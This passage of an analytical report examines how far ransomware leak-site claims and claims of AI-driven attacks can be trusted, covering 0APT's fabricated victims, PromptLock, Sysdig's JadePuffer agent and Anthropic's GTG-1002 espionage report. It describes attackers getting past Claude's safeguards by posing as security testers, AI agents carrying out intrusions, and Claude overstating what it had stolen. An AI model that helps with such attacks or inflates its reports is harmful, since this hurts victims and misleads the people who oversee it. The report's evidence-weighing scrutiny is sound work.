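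A match is good evidence that a listing is true, since victims have little reason to report an invented attack to the police or pay a firm to clean it up. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that a listing is false, because the victim may have told nobody or hired a different firm. Meurs and colleagues estimate that about 60% of attacks on medium and large companies appear on none of the three lists.

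The low rate for small companies could mean that groups invent small victims more often. But small companies are less able to pay for incident response and may doubt that the police will take them seriously. With only 23 listings, some of the gap could be chance.

The Dutch share is more than four times the 12% of attacks that businesses publicly confirmed in Comparitech's count for 2025. The comparison is rough because the countries and years differ, but it suggests that a large part of the unconfirmed claims on leak sites are true and that the companies named prefer not to discuss them. However, the Dutch data stop at the end of 2022, before RansomedVC, Mogilevich and FunkSec appeared and before the largest known fabrication.

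### 0APT's invented victims

A group calling itself 0APT opened a leak site at the end of January 2026 and listed around 200 organisations within a week. Security firms took an interest because new groups that start so fast are usually experienced criminals working under a new name.

They soon found that many of the names were generic and seemed to belong to no real company. Some listings were labeled "Payment Verified", which makes little sense because victims pay partly to keep their names off such sites. The supposed lists of stolen files were text documents of more than 20 gigabytes, whereas GuidePoint Security would have expected less than 10 megabytes. Intel 471 downloaded parts of some files and found no useful data, and in several cases only repeating empty bytes. Other researchers thought the server was sending random bits, which look much like a huge encrypted file to someone monitoring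 the download. An analyst could spend a week downloading them because Tor is slow.

GuidePoint Security also knew of at least two listed organisations that had investigated thoroughly and found no intrusion. This is much stronger evidence against the groups' claims than a failure to find proof of a breach, but it covers only two listings.

The site went offline on 8 February, after researchers had published their doubts, and returned the next day with a shorter list of 15 or more large multinationals. By then, 0APT's false claims had reportedly led some of the companies it named to begin their incident-response procedures. More than a week after the site appeared, some threat intelligence providers still described 0APT as emerging and sophisticated. Comparitech left 0APT out of the January count after analysing many of its claims and failing to verify them. It kept 661 other claims that no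 victim had confirmed, so the decision must have depended on the quality of 0APT's evidence and not only on the lack of confirmation.

A feud between criminals produced better evidence. On 13 April 0APT published data from inside KryBit's operation, according to *0APT vs KryBit* (2026), a report by Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware. KryBit took over 0APT's servers the next day, defaced its site, and on 15 April published its access logs, source code and system files. Halcyon concluded from the logs that 0APT, which had been running its leak site from an Android phone, had invented all of its 190-odd initial victims and had never taken data from any of them.

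Halcyon and Bitdefender both accept the logs, although KryBit is a rival gang that had good reason to humiliate 0APT. The logs also match what other firms had found two months earlier. 0APT had lied about every company on its original list, but its leak about KryBit was genuine. It exposed KryBit's administrators, its affiliates and about 20 potential victims, none of whom had paid.

Halcyon's count of 190-odd listed victims covers the first week, while Bitdefender's count of 549 for 0APT combines 91 listings from late January with 458 from the following month. The logs, as Halcyon describes them, directly refute only the first week's listings. The evidence against the other 350 or so is that 0APT lacked the equipment to carry out a single real attack, and that GuidePoint Security found no listed victim with an intrusion it could attribute to the group. This evidence is convincing about the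 group as a whole, but nobody has published a check of each listing.

Removing 0APT's listings turns a rise in the number of claims into a fall. Bitdefender counted 3,014 listings across all leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, up 15% from 2,616 a year earlier. Without 0APT's 549, the count is 2,465, a fall of 6%. Removing only the 190 or so that can be disproved from the logs still leaves a rise of about 8%, so the size of the correction depends on how much proof one requires before removing a listing. Bitdefender also removed only 0APT's listings, and only from the 2026 count. If the listings from early 2025 also included fabrications, the real fall was smaller than 6%, or there was no fall.

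Even without 0APT, trackers disagree about how many victims extortion groups listed, regardless of whether the claims were true. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 2,122 listings for the same quarter, 14% fewer than Bitdefender's corrected figure. It attributed 166 victims to The Gentlemen, while Comparitech attributed 202.

### Recycled data and double listings

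The simplest false listings describe thefts that never happened. A listing can also mislead by referring to a real theft that another group carried out or that happened years ago. Hunters International listed Exela Technologies, an American company, in April 2024, and Exela confirmed the theft in breach notices that June. But Hive, the predecessor of Hunters International, had stolen the data in June 2022, so anyone who dated the theft by the listing would be off by almost two years.

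Bitdefender assembled 49 organisations that each appeared on the leak sites of two groups in the first half of 2026, for a total of 98 listings. It chose these cases to study why double listings happen, so they don't show how common they are. It found several explanations:

- Two brands belong to the same criminal network, and both post the same break-in. Three victims appeared under the name Devman and then under DragonForce, which Bitdefender attributes to affiliates moving between them.
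- An affiliate who hasn't received a share of the ransom takes the data to another group. This reportedly happened after Change Healthcare, an American company, paid the group ALPHV in 2024, and the data reappeared with RansomHub.
- Two groups really do breach the same organisation, sometimes because it never fixed its weaknesses and sometimes because a broker sold the same stolen password to both.
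- The second group simply copies the first. A group called Dispossessor reposted whole lists of victims from Clop, LockBit and Hunters International.

The median gap between the two listings was 12 days. Five pairs appeared on the same day, and 16 were at least 31 days apart. Bitdefender suggests that a longer gap makes two separate breaches more likely, but it doesn't treat the gap as conclusive. These gaps are between listing dates, and a group may wait weeks after a breach before posting.

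Double listings can inflate a tracker's count, just as duplicates inflate the OECD's. Researchers measuring accuracy also have to decide in advance whether a listing counts as true if the theft happened, or only if it was a new breach by the group that posted it. The Exela listing meets only the first standard.

### Bounds on the true share

Nobody knows what share of listings is true, but the evidence sets limits. Suppose a tracker has *n* listings, of which victims or investigators have confirmed *c* and refuted *f*. If those confirmations and refutations are correct, the share of listings that are true lies between *c/n* (if every unresolved listing is false) and *(n − f)/n* (if every unresolved listing is true).

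Comparitech's first count for January 2026 can serve as an example, but it needs some adjustment because it includes attacks that no group claimed and leaves out 0APT.

1. The 661 unconfirmed attacks are all claims by groups, so all of them stay in.
2. Of the 50 confirmed attacks, Comparitech attributes at least 27 to a named group. It links at least 11 others to no group, and these come out. The remaining 12 could be either, so it is safest to leave them out for now.
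3. Comparitech excluded just over 80 listings by 0APT. They go back in as 80 refuted listings.

This gives *n* = 661 + 27 + 80 = 768, with *c* = 27 and *f* = 80. The lower bound is 27/768, or 3.5%, and the upper bound is 688/768, or about 90%. If all 12 uncertain attacks were also listings, the lower bound would rise to 5% and the upper bound would barely change. The later confirmations for January could raise the lower bound to at most about 9%.

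The public evidence supports only a wide interval, from 4% to 90%, for the share of listings that are true. A larger sample wouldn't narrow it, because its width is the share of listings that nobody has confirmed or refuted. Only more confirmations and refutations would help, and refutations are much rarer. A company that finds no intrusion has little reason to publish that result and may not want to repeat the accusation.

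The Dutch records give a much better lower bound. Of 63 listings, 33 matched the records and none were refuted, so the true share is between 52% and 100%. If 549 of the 3,014 listings in Bitdefender's data for early 2026 were false, at most 82% were true. The two results can't simply be combined, because they cover different groups, countries and years. Most listings by established groups probably involve a real theft, but a precise percentage would be a guess. The average for all groups can also change abruptly when one group that fabricates claims appears or disappears.

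### What makes a listing more credible

Because the average varies so much, judging listings one at a time is more useful. The best place to start is a sample of the stolen data. Intel 471 recommends looking for internal documents that could only have come from the named organisation. This matters because LockBit attributed genuine bank records to the wrong bank. The files should also be new, since material from an earlier leak suggests recycling. Bitdefender says that a group that posts a name with no sample has not shown that a breach took place.

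But somebody has to open the sample to check it, and 0APT counted on nobody doing so. GuidePoint Security chose not to download the victims' data because of the legal risk. Journalists and database editors face the same risk, so they will usually depend on the victim or on a security firm that is willing to examine the data.

A group's record also helps in judging its claims. Victims confirmed 172 of Qilin's 1,034 attacks in 2025 and 84 of Akira's 765. Those shares are low, but they prove that both groups break into organisations, which 0APT never did. A short record can mislead, because when Comparitech first published, it had no confirmations for any of Clop's 90 claims in January 2026, even though Clop had a long history of real attacks. Large batches of victims also deserve a closer look. Clop's 2023 batch had a common cause, the file-transfer servers, but 0APT did not explain how it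 had breached so many unrelated companies in a few days.

Signs of trouble at the organisation, such as an outage or a breach notice, support a listing if the dates fit. A listing is stronger evidence if it appears before the public knows of an attack, because it shows that the group has some inside knowledge. Anyone can list an organisation whose troubles are already in the news. Some organisations confirm an attack after being listed. IntraCare, a healthcare provider in New Zealand, did so in March 2026 after The Gentlemen had listed it.

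An organisation's denial is evidence against an extortion group's claim, but its strength depends on how thoroughly the organisation investigated. The two companies that concluded 0APT had not breached them had searched their systems in depth. Westend Dental, an American dental company, at first denied that ransomware had hit it in October 2020. Two years later it notified 450 people of the breach, and it was fined $350,000 for the delay.

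## Do criminals and security vendors exaggerate what AI did?

A company that admits to a ransomware attack confirms the breach, but it often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. Victims see the damage and the ransom note but rarely the attackers' tools. Criminals and security vendors both stand to gain from crediting AI.

Criminals and security vendors both exaggerate what AI did. In 2025, two widely repeated claims about AI-powered ransomware were wrong or badly misleading. But the evidence that attackers use AI became much stronger in 2026, so those two errors are a poor guide to whether the next claim is true.

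### How eight gangs became 80% of attacks

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a security company, released a working paper subtitled "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to groups that use AI. Their tables show how they reached the figure:

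1. They counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2024.
2. They labelled eight groups as users of AI: LockBit, RansomHub, Akira, ALPHV, BlackBasta, Cactus, DragonForce and FunkSec.
3. They added up every attack by those groups, which came to 2,272.
4. They divided 2,272 by 2,811.

The calculation doesn't require evidence that AI was used in any particular attack. If one member of LockBit had once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would count.

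The evidence for the labels is also thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the table cites only general overviews by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, it cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". The table therefore counts Akira's 314 attacks from 2024 as AI attacks on the basis of a prediction about 2025. The label fits FunkSec much better, since the group did develop its encryption software with AI tools, but FunkSec accounts for only 74 attacks, about 3% of the total. Another table attributes 34 attacks in 2023 to FunkSec, although the group first appeared in late 2024.

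Siegel and colleagues present the total of 2,811 as all recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by just ten groups in a later table: the eight labelled groups, plus Play with 340 and Medusa with 199. The total seems to leave out every other gang. Comparitech's count for 2024, which includes the others, was 5,631. The eight groups' attacks would be about 40% of that count, whether or not the attacks involved AI. The later table also describes all ten groups as "AI-associated", and by that standard the AI-associated share of the 2,811 would have been 100%.

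The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while its executive summary describes them as driven by AI. By September, Sivesind (2025) was claiming in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic was based on "comprehensive, real-world data".

According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many ransomware groups, objected that the paper falsely claimed, without evidence, that almost every major group was using AI. He also noted that it treats Emotet as AI-driven, although that malware had been gone for years. MIT Sloan took the paper down and put up a note about an update. It also removed references to the paper from its own article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and explained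 why in an editor's note. Michael Siegel replied that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. This is a reasonable position, but if a way to measure AI use still has to be found, the paper had no basis for reporting a figure to two decimal places.

In the same paper, Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by more than 1,000% since 2022. They cite a press release by SlashNext, an email security company. The press release's title reports a 1,265% increase since the launch of ChatGPT, but this refers to phishing emails in general, and a rise after the launch doesn't show that ChatGPT or any other model wrote them. The paper also reports a 60% increase in 2024 in phishing and deepfake fraud "linked to AI". It gives no source for this figure, so readers can't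 find out whose cases it covers or what counted as a link.

### A prototype that became "the first AI-powered ransomware"

Siegel and colleagues started from attacks and added AI to them. With PromptLock the AI was real, but there had been no attack.

A team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, led by the doctoral candidate Md Raz, built PromptLock to show that a language model could carry out every stage of a ransomware attack. They called the prototype "Ransomware 3.0". According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion began when they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. Security firms search VirusTotal for new malware, and one of them, ESET, found the files there.

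ESET (2025) announced the discovery on 27 August under the headline "ESET discovers PromptLock, the first AI-powered ransomware", but the announcement itself described the program as a proof of concept. ESET's longer account, *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), added that nobody had seen it in an actual attack. ESET could tell from the files that the program used a language model to write parts of its own code as it ran, but the files couldn't show who made them or whether anyone had used them against a victim.

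Two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned where the program had come from. On 3 September it added a note to its account saying that the researchers had been in touch and their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET kept its headline claim, maintaining that the samples were still "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

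The headline is defensible if "ransomware" means a type of program, but many readers would take "case" to mean that somebody had used it. The OECD's automated monitor was clearer. Its record, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), notes that the program had caused no harm and treats it as a possible future threat.

The correction took about a week, which is very fast, and it depended on luck. PromptLock's creators were academics who wanted credit for it. If the files had come from an anonymous hobbyist, or from a security company testing its own defences, they might never have been claimed, and the program could have entered the statistics as criminal malware.

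### What criminals advertise and what investigators find

Ransomware groups that rent out their software also promote it with claims about AI. Google's threat intelligence staff reviewed such offers in March 2026 in *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle et al., 2026) and were careful not to endorse the claims. They write that the group GLOBAL "reportedly" has an AI-assisted chat that analyses victims and helps with communications. Another, CHAOS, "purportedly" includes an AI chatbot, though its use is unclear. A third, BERT, "allegedly" uses AI to search data for ways to put pressure on victims.

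These features help with extortion after a break-in, not with the break-in itself, and the second may be little more than a label. An advertisement is good evidence that a group expects AI to attract affiliates, but weak evidence that the feature works or that anyone uses it. Confirming either would require the software itself, or records from inside the group like those that KryBit leaked about 0APT.

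Even when a group does use AI, its attacks may not be very harmful. FunkSec's leak site had more listings than any other between December 2024 and January 2025, but Sadayappan and colleagues found that many of the group's attacks, such as breaking into a website and threatening to release the data, appeared to have a low impact.

The same report describes how attackers got into the networks of organisations that hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, after ransomware attacks in 2025. In a third of the cases, investigators confirmed or suspected that the attackers had exploited a software flaw, most often in common firewalls and remote-access products. Most of those flaws were public before 2025. Among cases where Mandiant identified the way in, 21% involved stolen passwords. Mandiant found no voice phishing (phone calls in which the attacker impersonates someone) in the ransomware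 cases, although the method was common in several prominent campaigns that stole data without encrypting it.

Siegel and colleagues had named deepfake voices and videos among the ways AI helps ransomware gangs trick employees into installing malware. If Mandiant's ransomware cases involved no phone impersonation, cloned voices can't have been an important cause of them. But this doesn't rule out other uses of AI. An attacker could use a language model to find an unpatched firewall or write the code to exploit it, and the victim's logs might look the same as if a person had done the work. Mandiant's clients are also only a sample of victims, and models have become far better at hacking since 2025.

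### The AI agent that attacked a database

The best-known claim of an AI-run attack came from Sysdig, a cloud security company, on 1 July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig believes is the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", in which an AI agent carries out the attack. (An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step, takes it and responds to the result.) JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator. The agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords, and moved to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and entire databases, and left a ransom note.

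Within days, some news coverage had left out the human role in the attack. On 6 July The Next Web published Constantin's *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (2026), with a summary that said the agent had planned the attack and no human had directed it. On the same day, Michael Clark, who wrote the Sysdig report, told the news site CyberScoop that "a human still set up and pointed the operation". HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which reprints part of a TechCrunch story, reports that a person chose the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and supplied the password for the victim's database.

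HSToday points out that this doesn't contradict Sysdig's original claim, which was about the technical work. That is mostly fair, but Clark had also written that an "autonomous agent reasoned about its targets" and that an AI drove the operation "end-to-end", which encouraged the stronger reading. Another security firm, Expel, responded on 6 July with *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), which granted that autonomous attacks sound scary but urged readers to consider the wider context.

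Some details remain unsettled. Clark's report says the origin of the database password is unknown, but in the interview five days later, Clark said someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in. Sysdig may have learned more in the meantime, or Clark may have inferred this because the agent hadn't found the password itself. Clark also told CyberScoop that the attack had used several AI models, and mentioned access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of the TechCrunch story, includes the correction that the agent had stolen those keys from the server, and that they don't show which model ran the attack. The first interview was therefore not enough evidence to record the attack as misuse of Claude or ChatGPT.

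Clark offers four lines of evidence that a language model did the technical work, and they vary a great deal in strength:

- **Comments in the code.** The commands contained explanations in plain English, such as why one database was worth deleting before another. People rarely annotate commands they will use once, while language models do it by habit. This is good evidence that a model wrote the commands, but a person could have asked a chatbot for them and pasted them in.
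- **Speed.** After a failed login, the agent took 31 seconds to send a 15-line correction that fixed the specific cause. Similar corrections recur throughout the attack, which involved more than 600 distinct commands. A person with a chatbot would struggle to keep up that pace, so this is the best evidence that the software was running on its own.
- **A response to planted text.** The agent read a passage that someone had left on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words. This also happened in sessions weeks apart. An ordinary scanning tool couldn't do it, but Clark doesn't publish the text or the response, so outsiders can't judge how telling it was.
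- **The payment address.** The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is an example that appears in technical documentation, so a model might have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the operator might control it. Clark says Sysdig can't tell which explanation is right, so this adds little.

The word "planted" suggests that the first server was a decoy that Sysdig used to record attackers, although the report doesn't say so. A decoy would explain why Sysdig has such detailed records of the commands. It would also mean that only the database server belonged to a real victim, whom Sysdig hasn't named.

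The attack therefore supports some claims much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attacked a real organisation's database | Commands that Sysdig captured; no statement from a named victim | Strong, but from one firm |
| The attackers stole the data | A comment in the agent's code says the data was backed up elsewhere; Sysdig found no proof | Unconfirmed |
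| An AI agent carried out the technical steps | Speed and accuracy of corrections, comments, response to planted text | Strong, but from one firm |
| No human was involved | Clark says a person chose the victim and supplied the password | Refuted |
| The harm would not have happened without AI | Old flaws and familiar techniques; nobody knows how skilled the operator was | Not established |

The claim about stolen data resembles a leak-site listing, except that it appears in code an AI wrote. Clark rightly treats it as only an assertion. The ransom note is unreliable too. It implies that paying would restore the data, but it couldn't have, because the agent never saved the encryption key or sent it anywhere.

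Sysdig also has an interest in the story because it sells the kind of detection software Clark recommends. Other security firms have added little evidence. In its tracker *Ransomware*, the vendor WatchGuard notes that most of what is known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig, but still says that the agent acted "without human intervention". On 20 July, Mascellino (2026) reported a second campaign in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, but this isn't independent corroboration either, because Sysdig published those findings too.

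Better support for the general claim came in November, from a different firm and a different attack. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Marius Baciu of Bitdefender describes a ransomware attack in which a person carried out some parts and an AI agent working in a loop carried out others. Bitdefender investigated the case itself, so its evidence doesn't depend on Sysdig being right. The report also separates the human's work from the AI's, which is much more informative than calling the whole attack "AI-powered". Baciu says the firm had not investigated an attack of this kind before, so they were probably uncommon in its work until then, though its investigators may have missed earlier ones.

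### Early warnings and missing traces

Vendors can reply that a warning is useful before anyone gets hurt. ESET argued that PromptLock showed how AI could automate several stages of an attack, whatever its makers intended. The NYU team agreed about the danger. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains that the prototype wouldn't work outside a laboratory, but Raz thought real attackers were probably developing similar tools.

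They were right about where attacks were heading. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google's analysts later saw attackers deploy malware that used language models, and called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Sysdig published its report on JadePuffer ten months after ESET's announcement, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the PromptLock mix-up that AI ransomware was only marketing.

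Clark makes a similar case for JadePuffer. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* quotes Clark calling it "a warning sign", but also reports that a human organised the attack. An early warning doesn't need exaggeration to work, though. ESET could have put "prototype" in its headline and alerted the same defenders. Overstatement can also lead companies to misspend limited security budgets, for example by buying a deepfake detector in response to the 80% figure while leaving an old firewall unpatched. Clark's practical advice is mostly to install updates, change default settings and keep databases off the public internet, all of which would also stop human attackers.

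Vendors also reply that AI often leaves no trace. A fluent phishing email could come from a language model or a competent writer, and the recipient usually can't tell which. It is similarly hard to tell who or what wrote a piece of code once somebody removes the comments. Sysdig could recognise that JadePuffer used an AI agent partly because the operator hadn't hidden the agent's commentary, and a more careful operator could presumably instruct an agent to write none. AI companies can see more of this use, but they publish only selected cases.

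This is a good reason to treat the cases that investigators identify as a minimum, but it doesn't justify a high estimate. If most AI use is invisible, the available evidence is compatible with AI playing a part in 10% of ransomware attacks or in 80%, so no one should report either number as a finding.

### What models can do and what attackers have done

Much of the scepticism in 2025 rested on the limits of the models, and that argument is out of date. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models succeeded without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

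A report that an AI agent carried out a whole attack is therefore no longer technically implausible. But the institute's result isn't evidence that any criminal has done the same. The network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would normally have to get around the safeguards, choose a victim, avoid detection and collect the money.

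Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out how capability relates to harm. They call capability tests an "imperfect proxy" for risk, and break the expected harm from a type of attack into four factors:

*expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

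Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If a new model doubles the chance of success to 10% and every group uses it, the harm doubles to $100 million. If only 10 of the groups use it, the harm rises to $55 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same test result can lead to very different amounts of harm.

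Murray and colleagues estimated the actual numbers for nine kinds of attack, using human experts and language models standing in for experts. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk, and the estimates rose significantly further for systems that could reliably complete every task in the study's benchmarks. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Tests like the UK institute's can improve the estimate of how often an attack would succeed, but only investigations of real attacks can show how many criminals have adopted these models and how often they use them.

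## Can outsiders check AI companies' own reports of misuse?

A security firm that investigates an attack can examine the victim's network, but it has to infer from speed or coding style whether the attacker used AI. The company that runs the model can read the attacker's conversation with it, so it often holds the only direct evidence of AI involvement and decides how much to publish. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that an attack happened, but they usually have to rely on the company's account of what the AI did.

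### What an AI company can see

AI companies publish threat reports describing malicious activity they say they have observed. They base these reports on account details, prompts, the model's answers and its tool calls, which are instructions to other software such as a network scanner. If someone uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try stolen passwords on a server, Anthropic can in principle see the request, the commands and the server's responses.

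Anthropic can't see the server itself, what the attackers did with stolen data after the session ended, or their work with other companies' models. OpenAI warns in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so each developer may see only part of it.

Even the account used can mislead investigators about who misused a model or which model they used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so its activity would have looked like that of the legitimate customers. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. A criminal who bought that service could sincerely but wrongly tell the police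 that Claude had helped.

### The November 2025 espionage report

The most disputed threat report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic wrote that in mid-September 2025 it had detected an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group had built a framework that split attacks into small tasks and handed them to copies of Claude Code. To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for security companies testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

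Anthropic said the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into "a handful" of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention.

The 13-page report has a diagram of the framework, a description of each phase and two examples with timings. It contains no logs, sample prompts or indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders can search their systems for). It identifies the targets only by type, such as technology corporations, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

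The report also gives no grounds for blaming China, though Anthropic supplied some later. In testimony to Congress in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, cited the network the group used to hide its location, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Working hours are easy to fake. The network evidence could be stronger, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

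Anthropic acknowledged that Claude "frequently overstated findings", for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. A log in which Claude reports a successful theft is therefore weak evidence that the theft took place. The data that the victim's server sent back, or the victim's own account, would be much better evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" the successful intrusions and notified affected organisations, but didn't explain how it had validated them.

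### What 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic has described this figure in several ways. In the full report, it is a share of "all tactical work". In a shorter web summary, Anthropic (2025) describes it as a share of the whole campaign, with perhaps four to six critical decisions left to humans. Graham called it a share of the campaign's tasks in written testimony, and a share of "the work that previously required humans" in the spoken version. These could be very different quantities. For example, if every request to scan a server counts as a task, a model can perform thousands of tasks while a human's choice of victim counts as only one.

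The two timed examples also don't reproduce Anthropic's estimate that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time is therefore between about 1% and 14%, though the examples may leave out other human work.

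The 80 to 90% figures leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building it was the hardest part of the system and was "human intensive". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacks took 100 hours of work, of which Claude did 85, and that people spent another 100 hours on the framework. Claude's share would be 85% of the work on the attacks but about 43% of the total. A figure of 80 to 90% could therefore be accurate for the attacks and still understate how much human work the operation needed.

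Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In its summary, it first gave the peak as "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. No person types that fast, so the pace is good evidence of automation. It is weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions, because ordinary scanning software also works faster than people do. Anthropic released nothing comparable to the timed correction that Sysdig published from the JadePuffer attack.

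### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who had challenged MIT Sloan's ransomware figure, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing indicators "within private circles" and didn't want to give them to the general public. Private sharing gives defenders in those circles something to work with, but it doesn't help anyone else check the report. Publishing the indicators would have let outsiders check only part of it, because an internet address in a victim's logs can show that the group attacked but not that Claude issued the commands.

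Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but noted that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often humans had to step in. Graham partly answered these questions in testimony, confirming that humans had to approve the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft of data, and conceding that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. Easterly had also asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failure, which Anthropic still hadn't published.

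Others doubted that the model could have done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, as saying "I continue to refuse to believe" that attackers get more out of these models than anyone else. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the errors pointed to advanced automation under human direction. In the same article, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but thought the critics had missed the point, which was that an AI had coordinated them.

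The attacks with AI agents that Sysdig and Bitdefender documented in 2026 make Tentler's doubt much less plausible. Easterly's questions still apply because they concern what happened in this campaign, not what is possible.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen. Graham said they used Claude because it was among the best models available. Both explanations are guesses about motive, and neither is evidence of who the operators were.

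### A year of repetition

More than a year later, no victim appears to have come forward, and no government appears to have published its own findings. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) relied on Anthropic's report. The AIID attaches 34 reports to its record of the campaign, but the number means little because articles such as AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025) retell the company's account. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, lists more than 20 techniques and cites the same reference for each, presumably Anthropic's report.

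Some retellings contain details that readers could mistake for independent knowledge. CyberScoop's article opens with the claim that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic reported 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes about 30 American targets, but Graham's written testimony refers to foreign governments and global companies. Malpedia, a malware reference work, says in its entry *GTG-1002* that the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report, and Graham testified that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

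The campaign is probably real. Anthropic notified victims and authorities who could have contradicted its account, and Graham repeated the main claims under oath. But the lack of contradiction is weak evidence, because victims of espionage have many reasons to stay silent. Until someone else who has seen the evidence vouches for the account, a database should mark both the intrusions and Claude's share of the work as unconfirmed.

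### How the companies' reports compare

Outsiders can check much more in some threat reports than in others. The table compares Anthropic's two reports with four of OpenAI's: OpenAI (2025), an overview from October; *Cyber Operation* (2025), on phishing; *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), on scams and propaganda; and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). For Google, it uses the opening statement that Royal Hansen, a vice president for security, gave at the same hearing as Graham.

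| Source | Traces an outsider can look up | Outside support | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Names of groups that other firms track | Overlap with reporting on groups tracked by Proofpoint and Volexity, including a shared email address | More than 40 networks since February 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Posts on X and Telegram, some by the named Russian network Rybar | A lead from WhatsApp in the scam case | Individual cases |
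| Google, December 2025 | None in the statement | None in the statement | None |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | None | None published | Roughly 30 targets, "a handful" of intrusions |
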